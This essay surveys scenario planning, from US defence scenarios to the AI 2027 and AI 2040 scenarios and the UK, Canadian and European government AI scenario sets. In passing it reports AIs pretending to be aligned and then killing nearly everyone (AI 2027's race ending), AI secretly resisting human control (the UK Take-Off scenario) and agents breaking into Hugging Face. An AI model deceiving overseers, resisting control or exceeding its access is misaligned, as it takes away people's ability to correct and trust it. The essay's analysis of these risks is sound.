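The services began to write shared scenarios themselves in 2019, and *Joint Force Operating Scenarios* (Spaeder, Adams and colleagues, 2021) argues for making this arrangement permanent. Planners from the services and Special Operations Command took a scenario approved by the policy office and worked out how they would fight it. This took them six months, compared with 12 to 18 months under the old system. They left gaps and possible solutions open for further study. When the Marine Corps announced a drastic reorganisation a month later, the planners could change the Marine forces without rewriting the campaign. The Marines used the result in five wargames.

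Supporters chose to report these results, and three of the four were working on Marine Corps planning at the time. Only the services and Special Operations Command could vote in the first round, while the civilian offices took part without voting. This arrangement was faster, but it gave control of the common assumptions to the organisations whose budgets depended on them.

The Pentagon's leaders then set department-wide rules. In 2021 the deputy defence secretary created an Analysis Working Group, which can independently assess studies that go to the top leaders. Under a memo of February 2022, campaign analyses must include at least one case based on the common starting point and should include others that depart from it. Studies must also offer several options and test what happens if new technology works better or worse than planned. GAO counted its recommendations as implemented, but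 warned that keeping the scenarios current would take sustained attention. The Pentagon has published little about how well the services follow the rules.

The common case lets leaders compare the Navy's results with the Air Force's, and the other cases show how far each result depends on the common assumptions. This division of labour is sensible in principle, but it works only if somebody reads the other cases, and nobody did when the first scenarios listed variables.

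### The Taiwan scenario

In Pentagon language, a "pacing" challenge is the one whose difficulty sets the standard for American forces. The 2022 defence strategy called China the "pacing challenge" (Fortune, 2026). In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, went further in secret interim guidance, which made preventing a rapid Chinese seizure of Taiwan, while also defending the United States, the "sole pacing scenario". The Washington Post obtained the guidance, and Stars and Stripes (2025) reprinted its story. In planning for war with a major power, the Pentagon would consider only China. It would accept more risk in other regions and leave Russia largely to European allies.

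A single scenario of this kind makes priorities clear. The guidance called for more submarines, bombers and unmanned ships in the region, bombs that can destroy underground targets, and supplies stored in advance. The argument against planning around one scenario is that the United States may have to fight somewhere else first. A congressional aide told the Post that members of both parties found the guidance confusing, because the administration was then attacking the Houthis in Yemen and putting pressure on Iran. The United States and Israel later went to war with Iran, a conflict outside the scenario. *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that this war severely depleted the interceptors and precision weapons on which American strategy in the Pacific depends, and that replacing them will take years.

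China could also put pressure on Taiwan without invading. Doshi and colleagues consider a blockade as well as an invasion. The organisers of a 2026 cyber exercise said that Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taiwan's government without starting open war (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Missiles that can sink an invasion fleet would be of little use against such attacks.

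Another objection is that accepting the Taiwan scenario as the test of American forces means accepting that the United States should be able to fight for the island, much as the Orange planners had to accept that it would defend the Philippines. *A second island chain strategy for Asia* (Kavanagh 2026), published by a think tank that favours military restraint, names two American interests in Asia worth protecting by force, the homeland and access to major markets and trade routes, and does not include defending Taiwan.

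It is unclear whether the Pentagon still uses Taiwan as its only pacing scenario. The Department of Defense's *2025 Interim National Defense Strategic Guidance* (2025) was to remain in force until the next defence strategy, which appeared in January 2026. That strategy ranks China second among its priorities and keeps the aim of a "strong denial defense" in the Pacific, but Army Times (2026) found Taiwan notably absent from it. The officially released version of the interim guidance blacks out the whole section on how to size the forces. Most passages of the guidance also bore a marking that barred foreigners from reading them, so European allies could not officially read the scenario behind the request that they take on more of the burden.

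Even someone with full access could not be sure whether the scenario was a good choice. If China never attacks, the preparations may have deterred it, or it may never have intended to attack. Outsiders can usually find out how long planners took and which documents leaders ignored, but they can seldom tell whether different scenarios would have produced better forces.

### Capabilities-based planning

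Some planners start from a military task instead of a particular war. The Pentagon's 2001 defence review adopted this approach in principle, putting more weight on how an enemy might fight than on who the enemy would be. Paul Davis of RAND set out the best-known version in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning* (2002).

In the earlier example, the task would be to stop an invasion fleet, with no country named. Planners list the conditions that could change the result, such as the amount of warning, the size of the fleet and the use of nearby air bases. They then test each mix of forces under many combinations of these conditions and record where it succeeds, much as analysts do in robust decision making. Ten squadrons might succeed whenever nearby bases are open and fail otherwise, while a mix of submarines and four squadrons might need two weeks' warning. Finally, planners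 compare the mixes across other tasks and choose one that fits a fixed budget.

Under Davis's method, planners still need a small number of scenarios as test cases, but choose them to cover the range of conditions rather than for their likelihood. This guards against preparing for only one version of one war. It also leaves no obvious limit on what to prepare for, since someone can always imagine a larger fleet, so the budget ends up setting one. The method also needs many model runs. Davis's 2016 RAND report, *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, found that the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff no longer had much ability to model whole campaigns, and that the earlier modelling had also had serious problems.

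An AI testing centre could also plan around a task, such as detecting the theft of a model within a day. It could vary the thieves' methods and the lab's size without predicting the year in which AI agents will be able to do month-long tasks.

### Assumption-based planning

Organisations that already have a plan can instead examine its assumptions. For the US Army, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a five-step method called assumption-based planning, which Dewar described in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*.

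1. List the assumptions on which the plan rests, and mark those whose failure would force a major change. Dewar calls these "load-bearing".
2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail during the life of the plan, and how.
3. For each one, name a signpost, an event or threshold that would show that the assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
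5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

Applied to Orange with hindsight, the steps might have produced the following table.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The garrison can hold Manila Bay until the fleet arrives | Japan can land far more men in a month than the garrison can resist | Enlarge the garrison | Plan a slow advance without a base in the Philippines |
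| The United States and Japan will fight alone | Japan signs a pact with another major power, as it did with Germany in 1936 | Use diplomacy to keep the two apart | Prepare a plan for war in both oceans |

The method suits organisations that want to keep a single reference scenario, because they can share its assumptions and signposts as well as its story. It also takes little work. The standards body's six staff could note that their plan assumes no agents that can complete month-long projects before 2028, choose a signpost such as an agent completing a two-week project in 2026, and draft a shorter test to use if that happens.

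Listing a plan's assumptions cannot reveal one that nobody thinks to write down, so outsiders should help with the list. Noticing a signpost also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Officers in the Philippines reported for years that the garrison could not hold out, but nobody had agreed in advance what would happen if they were right. A signpost triggers action only if the parties also settle who must respond to it and with what authority.

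## Single published AI narratives: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Nobody can order AI labs, governments and standards bodies in several countries to plan against one scenario, as an American defence secretary can order the armed services to do. An AI scenario therefore becomes a common reference only if enough of them choose to use it. The best-known candidate is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025 and compared to the US military's gaming of Taiwan scenarios. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind it, published *AI 2040*, which describes what governments should do rather than what they probably will do.

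### The story and its two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already written a shorter scenario in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, it anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the predicted rise in AI propaganda had not happened, and that the chip controls came in 2022 instead of 2024. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style for the group.

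The group wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking at each point what would most likely happen next. They scrapped the first complete draft and repeated the process. They drew on trends in AI progress, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take roles in an imagined future. Even if each step is the most likely one, a long story can be very unlikely as a whole because every step has to happen (the conjunction rule).

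| Period | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order food or edit a spreadsheet but are unreliable. Specialised agents begin to change programming. |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds the world's largest data centres and trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. |
| Early 2026 | AI automates much of the work of coding. |
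| Mid-2026 | The Chinese government brings its country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority. |
| 2027 | AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence, meaning that it is better than the best people at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. |

AI 2027 splits into two endings when OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is speeding up the company's research 50-fold. OpenBrain does not know whether Agent-4 is aligned, that is, whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues, and the AIs pretend to be aligned until they have enough power to kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain holds back and people keep control, but a very small group ends up with most of the power.

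The group wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, then added a second ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful one. *AI 2027* therefore follows a single trajectory until 2027 and two after that. The early date falls in the shared part, so a planner who reads both endings still sees only one account of how fast AI will improve.

### A year in the title

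When *AI 2027* appeared, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. The most likely year can come before the median because such forecasts have a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and 38% later. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is 30%, and the median falls early in 2029.

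Many readers took the title AI 2027 as a firm prediction. The AI Futures Project added a note to the website in November 2025 explaining that it was not one, and in January 2026 published a post correcting common misunderstandings of its forecasts. Climate researchers had a similar problem with RCP8.5, which users kept calling "business as usual" regardless of what its developers had meant.

In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo described how the median had moved. The later dates in the table come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and the November update by Lifland and colleagues.

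| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the group began writing | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

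The table's milestones differ, so it does not show one forecast moving steadily, but it does show how much people can disagree behind a single story. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Both have since moved their forecasts towards 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

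### How the predictions turned out

The AI Futures Project included many dated figures in AI 2027 so that people could check them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The start of 2027 is 21 months after AI 2027 was published, and 21 divided by 0.65 is about 32, so at that pace the events of early 2027 would happen in late 2027, and those of December 2027 in mid-2029.

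| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| A lead of three to nine months for the top company | At most two months over its American rivals |
| Widespread automation of coding in early 2026 | Largely correct |
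| The Chinese government combines the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

The February score is 58% to 66% when the group combines predictions by subject and 75% when it averages them individually, because nearly half of the individual predictions concern computing power. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. It listed public concern about AI as the biggest error, because the survey the group had chosen to measure it showed no increase.

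In November the group reported that AI was speeding up AI progress about 1.7 times, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. It had earlier been the measure furthest behind, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start, as one of the forecasters explained in reply to an outside review on the blog Second Thoughts. The November figure is uncertain because it rests on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress about 1.2 times.

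The group graded its own work, although it published the spreadsheet behind the February scores. More importantly, the results so far cover only the less contested part of the scenario. Epoch AI found that people with short and long timelines predicted 2025 about equally well, so a good record for 2025 and 2026 provides little evidence about whether AI research will speed up sharply once AI can do the coding.

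### Who read it

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended it, Senator Bernie Sanders interviewed Kokotajlo, and a member of the group testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story went "mega viral". It also inspired at least one rival scenario, *Europe 2031*, whose writers disagree with the group on some points. The group wanted others to write alternatives and had planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones.

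It is harder to establish whether anyone plans with *AI 2027*. Politicians may read a scenario without telling any agency to prepare for it. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *AI 2040* (2026), one commenter guessed that politicians' staff read the group's scenarios, while another doubted that policymakers would find them persuasive. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) described asking at a technology critic's book talk why protesters against data centres and campaigners against extinction had so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. A scenario can be a focal point only among people who expect one another to use it, and *AI 2027* is much better placed to become one among AI researchers than among the officials who would have to coordinate with them.

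### The case for one detailed story

AI Futures Project's main argument for detailed scenarios is a test it calls scenario scrutiny. Under this test, described in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, anyone proposing a policy should try to write a concrete, plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests. A writer who cannot finish the story has probably found a flaw in the policy.

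The group's plan was for the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. While working out the story, the group realised that each side would need a way to check that the other had really paused, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. It added an emergency programme to develop that technology several steps earlier in the story, and gave the research a higher priority in its actual recommendations.

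Another example is laws that make AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. In the Agent-4 crisis, OpenBrain risks losing control of its AI if it continues and losing its lead to China if it stops. Fear of a lawsuit over a past product would hardly affect this choice. The group admits that a supporter of liability could reply that the story is implausible, or that the law targets a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI. In a slow-progress scenario, courts would have years to make companies pay for such misuse. Because the same policy can fail in one scenario and succeed in another, a planner needs more than one scenario to learn when it works.

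Passing scenario scrutiny is only a minimum requirement. The group compares it to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which can reveal a bad design but does not by itself earn the firm the contract. Robust decision making searches much more widely, but it needs a computer model of the consequences. Scenario scrutiny needs only a careful writer and some critics, so it is useful where no trusted model exists.

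The AI Futures Project concedes several costs:

- **Disputes over detail.** A story does not show which details matter or how confident the writer is in each. Nobody writes "then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI".
- **Illusory confidence.** Writers can become surer of their views while remaining confused about parts they skipped over.
- **Anchoring.** Writers and readers may rely too heavily on one path, even though the best guess about the future may still be unlikely.
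- **Reading time.** A busy official can absorb a list of principles much faster than a 50-page story.

Footnotes and outside reviewers help with the first two. To reduce anchoring, the group recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds and wants to write many scenarios with different starting conditions. Experiments on vivid stories suggest that anchoring is a real danger and that adding scenarios does not always remove it.

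### Objections to the forecast

Some of the strongest doubts about AI 2027's dates came from people who had worked on them. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's forecasters did. The AI Futures Project also published an incorrect graph of its forecast. Progress on one measure of coding ability was 0.66 times as fast as the graph's curve, but 1.04 times as fast as the curve the model actually implied.

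That measure was METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In August the forecasters acknowledged that using it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a task an AI must manage before a company could do without its programmers, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will accelerate. The forecasters responded by adding other methods, including one based on u, the number of times faster that programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They assume that u − 1 grows exponentially:

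u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the speed-up today, t is the number of months from now, and d is the number of months that u − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's central estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. On these estimates, u − 1 grows from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the speed-up today were 1.2, the top of a METR study's range, which METR considered too low, it would take about 33 months, until May 2029. With a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027.

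Kokotajlo was struck that the new methods and the old one gave nearly the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all of them, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, George Hotz (geohot, 2026), whose company makes a hardware product about as complex as a mobile phone, objects that a lack of intelligence rarely holds up physical work. Hotz points out that a chip takes three months to make and that AI cannot speed up the boat that delivers it. The group's forecast of a take-off depends mainly on better software running on existing chips, so slow factories would not prevent it. The objection is stronger against forecasts of what follows the take-off, such as rapid growth in robots and data centres. It also applies in part to research, because AI researchers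 need chips to run experiments.

### The rival picture of AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known alternative, the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, with large effects that take decades because companies, professions and laws adapt slowly. A new method has to become a reliable product, and people then have to reorganise their work around it. They therefore recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations, which they think would concentrate power.

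In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replied that its biggest disagreement with *AI as Normal Technology* was over the basic picture. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and thinks the resulting systems would make irrelevant any present-day list of things AI can't do. It argues that slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay self-improvement, because AI research takes place inside AI companies that are eager to automate it.

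The central question is therefore how much of AI research AI can do. In the summer of 2026, Kapoor and others reported that AI systems were still poor at coming up with original research ideas. Kokotajlo answered that even in *AI 2027* this ability does not appear until mid-2027. In early results from P-Zero Research, one model had also matched human experts at judging which research to pursue, at least on tasks with checkable answers. METR's November estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration is further evidence that the loop has begun. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about how fast other industries will change, even if the group is right about the labs. An employment ministry and a cybersecurity agency might reasonably plan with different scenarios.

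### Whether a race story feeds a race

A story about an AI race could persuade governments to race. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that the AI Futures Project inadvertently strengthens a harmful narrative about competition with China. He would rather challenge the premise, because a country that loses control of its AI has not won. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, but gave two reasons for the group's approach: policymakers in Washington already think in terms of a race, and the group's recommendations make sense even for someone who accepts that view.

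Whether a story can have this effect depends on what the governments stand to gain. Suppose two governments each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. Each gets 4 if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each then does better by racing only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to race. A popular story that raised this estimate from 40% to 60% on both sides would start a race that neither wanted. If racing alone were worth 5, both would race whatever they expected, so the story would make no difference.

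Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country. If so, the situation is closer to one in which a country's decision to race depends on what it expects its rival to do. *AI 2027* could then push readers toward racing or away from it. Its account of China catching up makes a rival's race seem more likely, but its "race" ending makes winning look worthless.

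There is little direct evidence on whether a published AI narrative changes government policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compared three influential texts about AI and concluded that each treats the technology's path as already determined, which narrows the policies people consider. It also cites research on government documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that such visions can lock countries in, because investments require returns. Its sample did not include *AI 2027*, and a study of texts cannot show whether one changed a government's policy. The Chinese mobilisation predicted in *AI 2027* had not happened 16 months after publication.

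### AI 2040 as a shared plan

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a prescriptive scenario that describes its central proposal, Plan A, as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It assumes that governments adopt the plan, then tries to predict the consequences. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* also contrasts Plan A with four other responses.

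| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months, while keeping its lead over China |
| B | Slows down a little and also holds China back, for example through export controls or sabotage |
| A | Makes a deal with China for a slow, open and verified development of AI |
| S | Makes a deal with China to shut development down |

Under Plan A, all new AI chips go to monitored data centres. Centres that only answer customers' questions keep those conversations private, and their design makes them very inefficient for training. Centres that train models publish everything they do, so inspectors can check that the rules are being followed, and companies in more countries can catch up. AI keeps improving, and by 2035 it matches the best human professionals in nearly every field.

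A shared plan coordinates people differently from a shared forecast. A standards body can use *AI 2027* without waiting for anyone else, by preparing a test in case AI automates coding in 2027. The forecast is useful to the extent that events resemble it or other organisations prepare for the same events. A test designed for Plan A's monitored data centres is useful only if governments build them. Plan A is also meant to be self-fulfilling, since every government that prepares for a deal makes it easier to reach.

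A low probability is therefore a weaker objection to a shared plan than to a forecast. Kokotajlo put the chance of Plan A at 18% in August, up from 15% before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His estimate for Plan D fell from 30% to 20%. Suppose equipment for checking compliance with a deal costs 1 unit to develop and is worth 10 if the deal happens. It is worth developing if the chance of a deal is above 10%. But if there is no deal, a cybersecurity agency that expected superintelligence in 2040 would be ten years late, according to the scenario itself.

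### Reactions to Plan A

Axios' *First look* (2026) presented the launch as a new warning from the people who had predicted dire outcomes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander called the plan "a wish list". A reader commenting on the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, found the politics implausible. The reader argued that if voters were as angry about AI as the story assumes, a president would probably take over the AI companies, a possibility the story leaves out. Séb Krier objected that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. The group replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the opposite was true. Kokotajlo did regret that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China, and now thinks that strict domestic rules would be easier to pass and would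 make a deal more likely.

Tom Davidson criticizes the plan's foundations in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He points out that the deal holds back software while computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI could improve itself far faster than if nobody had made a deal. The table is based on a software take-off that would have lasted a year in 2030. Davidson cites the group's estimate that ten times the computing power makes the take-off about five times faster, while Kokotajlo guessed about three times on the podcast.

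| Year the deal collapses | Length of take-off at five times faster | Length at about three times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | Half a day | 4 days |

The group had considered this danger, and Davidson had raised it when commenting on a draft. Their answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's new data centres would have switches that let the other country disable them. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's. Kokotajlo describes this as a fail-safe that would be less likely to cause a war than firing missiles at data centres.

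Davidson doubts that a government would use it. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American centres only by accepting the loss of its own. To prevent a quick rebuild, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and so most of their economies. Fear of retaliation would therefore discourage enforcement, whereas in nuclear deterrence it discourages an attack. Davidson leans towards a different order, freezing the growth of computing power and letting software improve slowly. If this proved unsafe, governments could still add data centres later, whereas they would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy existing ones. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall. The exchange supports the case for detail, since this weakness would be hard to find in a general call for an international agreement.

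In *Plan A*, Thomas Larsen (2026), who led the work, calls for a large set of competing scenarios, both predictive and prescriptive, and notes that nobody has publicly worked through alternatives to the plan in nearly as much depth. Until someone does, readers will be comparing one detailed plan with several vague ones, and detail can make a plan look either more convincing or easier to attack.

### One model applied to a real delay

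On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve security and alignment, and said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The next day the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which estimates how much this and two related policies would slow AI down, using a baseline for each policy from the group's forecasting model.

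| Policy | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the take-off | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate for the longer waiting period is generous because it assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

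A single model is useful here because it measures all the policies against the same baseline. Without it, a reader might well assume that a six-week delay does more than a 14-day one. But the estimates measure only lost time, whereas Amodei's stated purpose was better security and alignment. If a company used the six weeks to prevent the theft of its model, the delay could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later.

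The figures also depend on the group's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research. The order of the policies is probably more reliable than the number of days. A regulator could test this by rerunning the comparison with the separate inputs of Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, whose central dates for an automated coder were more than two years apart in August, and then with a model built by someone who expects slower progress.

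## Sets of AI scenarios made for governments

Governments already have sets of competing scenarios like those Thomas Larsen called for, though they are much less detailed than *AI 2040*. The UK government, a workshop for Canadian officials and a European think tank have each produced five scenarios that run to about 2030, and none of the three assigned probabilities to its scenarios.

### How the UK government built its set

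The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises officials on scientific evidence, drafted its first set of AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, it identified five factors that would matter greatly by 2030 and were hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well governments cooperate.

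The team defined two extreme outcomes for each factor. Taking one extreme from each gives 2⁵, or 32, possible worlds. The team then checked every outcome against every other and removed the worlds that did not make sense, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they thought would make the most varied and informative set, so a scenario could be chosen for being different from the others even if it was unlikely.

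GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes five scenarios. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", businesses use capable but specialised systems to replace staff. In "AI Wild West", many moderately capable systems are spread among many actors, including authoritarian states. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful open-source models cause accidents and help criminals. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a system is so general that nobody can test it for every use. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than investors had hoped.

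The scenarios are baselines that assume no action by the UK government. The team left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require new policies. As a result, a department that wanted to prepare for an AI boom had no scenario to use.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced this set in June. It adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because the earlier set had combined AI's effect on employment with how widely people use AI. Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5. The five scenarios follow three trajectories, in which progress by 2030 has slowed (a capability score of 1), continued (3) or taken off (5).

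| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what seemed possible in 2026. Even at a capability score of 1, AI writes nearly all code, so the set has no scenario in which AI stays as it is.

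Slow Burn and Open Frontier assume the same level of AI capability, so a department can compare them to see how much depends on other things, such as whether anyone can download a strong model. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy make a similar pair. Take-Off is not paired with another scenario. Its AI systems secretly resist human control, its job losses are the heaviest in the set, and an arms race is under way. If a policy fails in Take-Off, nobody can tell which of these was the cause. A second take-off scenario, in which people kept control, would help show whether the loss of control was responsible.

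GO-Science also acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI leads to wider use, although laws, costs or public distrust could keep very capable AI out of most workplaces.

The rule against including UK policy is also hard to follow consistently. Augmented Growth depends on safety standards agreed by allies, including the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, to which Britain belongs. Britain would presumably have helped negotiate them. Officials cannot use this scenario as a baseline for judging what a British campaign for such standards would achieve, because the scenario already includes those standards.

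### How departments use the set

The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wants the new scenarios to be a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. Thirteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in the workshops. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists questions departments should ask, such as whether a plan still works in each scenario and what they would need to measure to know which one is approaching.

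GO-Science reports that departments have used the 2023 set widely and still ask for it. The best evidence of how they use it is a case study from the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials there assumed that AI would be highly capable, because they thought the open question was how the health system would use and govern advanced AI. They therefore kept only the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future.

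The officials then asked the same questions about all three scenarios, covering the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and used the answers to revise the scenarios. The case study shows that a department can adapt a general set of scenarios instead of writing its own. It describes a method but does not report that any policy changed as a result.

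Dropping the two slow scenarios removed a hard test for the health department. In Slow Burn, public opposition keeps AI out of some uses in healthcare, and legal and safety concerns limit what people let it do, so a plan that relied on AI to shorten waiting lists would do badly. Dropping them also means that if the Treasury tested its plans on all five scenarios, the two departments could compare their results on only three.

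### The Canadian and European sets

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how the organisers built the scenarios. They considered five speeds of progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three arrangements of developers (many, two or one). That makes 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

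- **AI Stall.** AI in 2030 is barely more capable than in 2026, but people use it far more.
- **Precarious Precipice.** AI matches people in many skills and may or may not be about to advance suddenly.
- **Hypercompetition.** Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- **Hyperpower.** One company or country controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue superintelligence.** Nobody can control it.

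The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They left out a world where AI stays at about human level, since they expected such systems to produce superintelligence almost at once. They also thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers hope for this.

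Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to prepare. This is a good argument for some preparations, but it does not establish how many. At 5%, a measure that costs £1 million is worth taking only if it would prevent more than £20 million of harm if such AI arrived. A list of emergency contacts easily meets that standard, but a ban on a whole line of research needs much more justification.

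The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI* for policymakers in general. Each of its five scenarios has two endings, to show how the same trajectory might turn out well or badly. In "Plateau", for example, AI runs short of good training data, and a company makes one last enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints investors, but people get cheap, useful tools and time to adapt. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards.

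CFG started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States and China both join a binding safety agreement. Nine such questions give 512 combinations. Ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 of them, so a few judgements about which answers belong together eliminated most of the combinations. CFG also ruled out powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse. It thought this might well happen, but misuse mattered more to policymakers and it wanted to keep the set small.

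| | GO-Science | CFG | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Five | Five, with ten endings | Five |
| Probabilities | None | None | None, but comments that some are unlikely |
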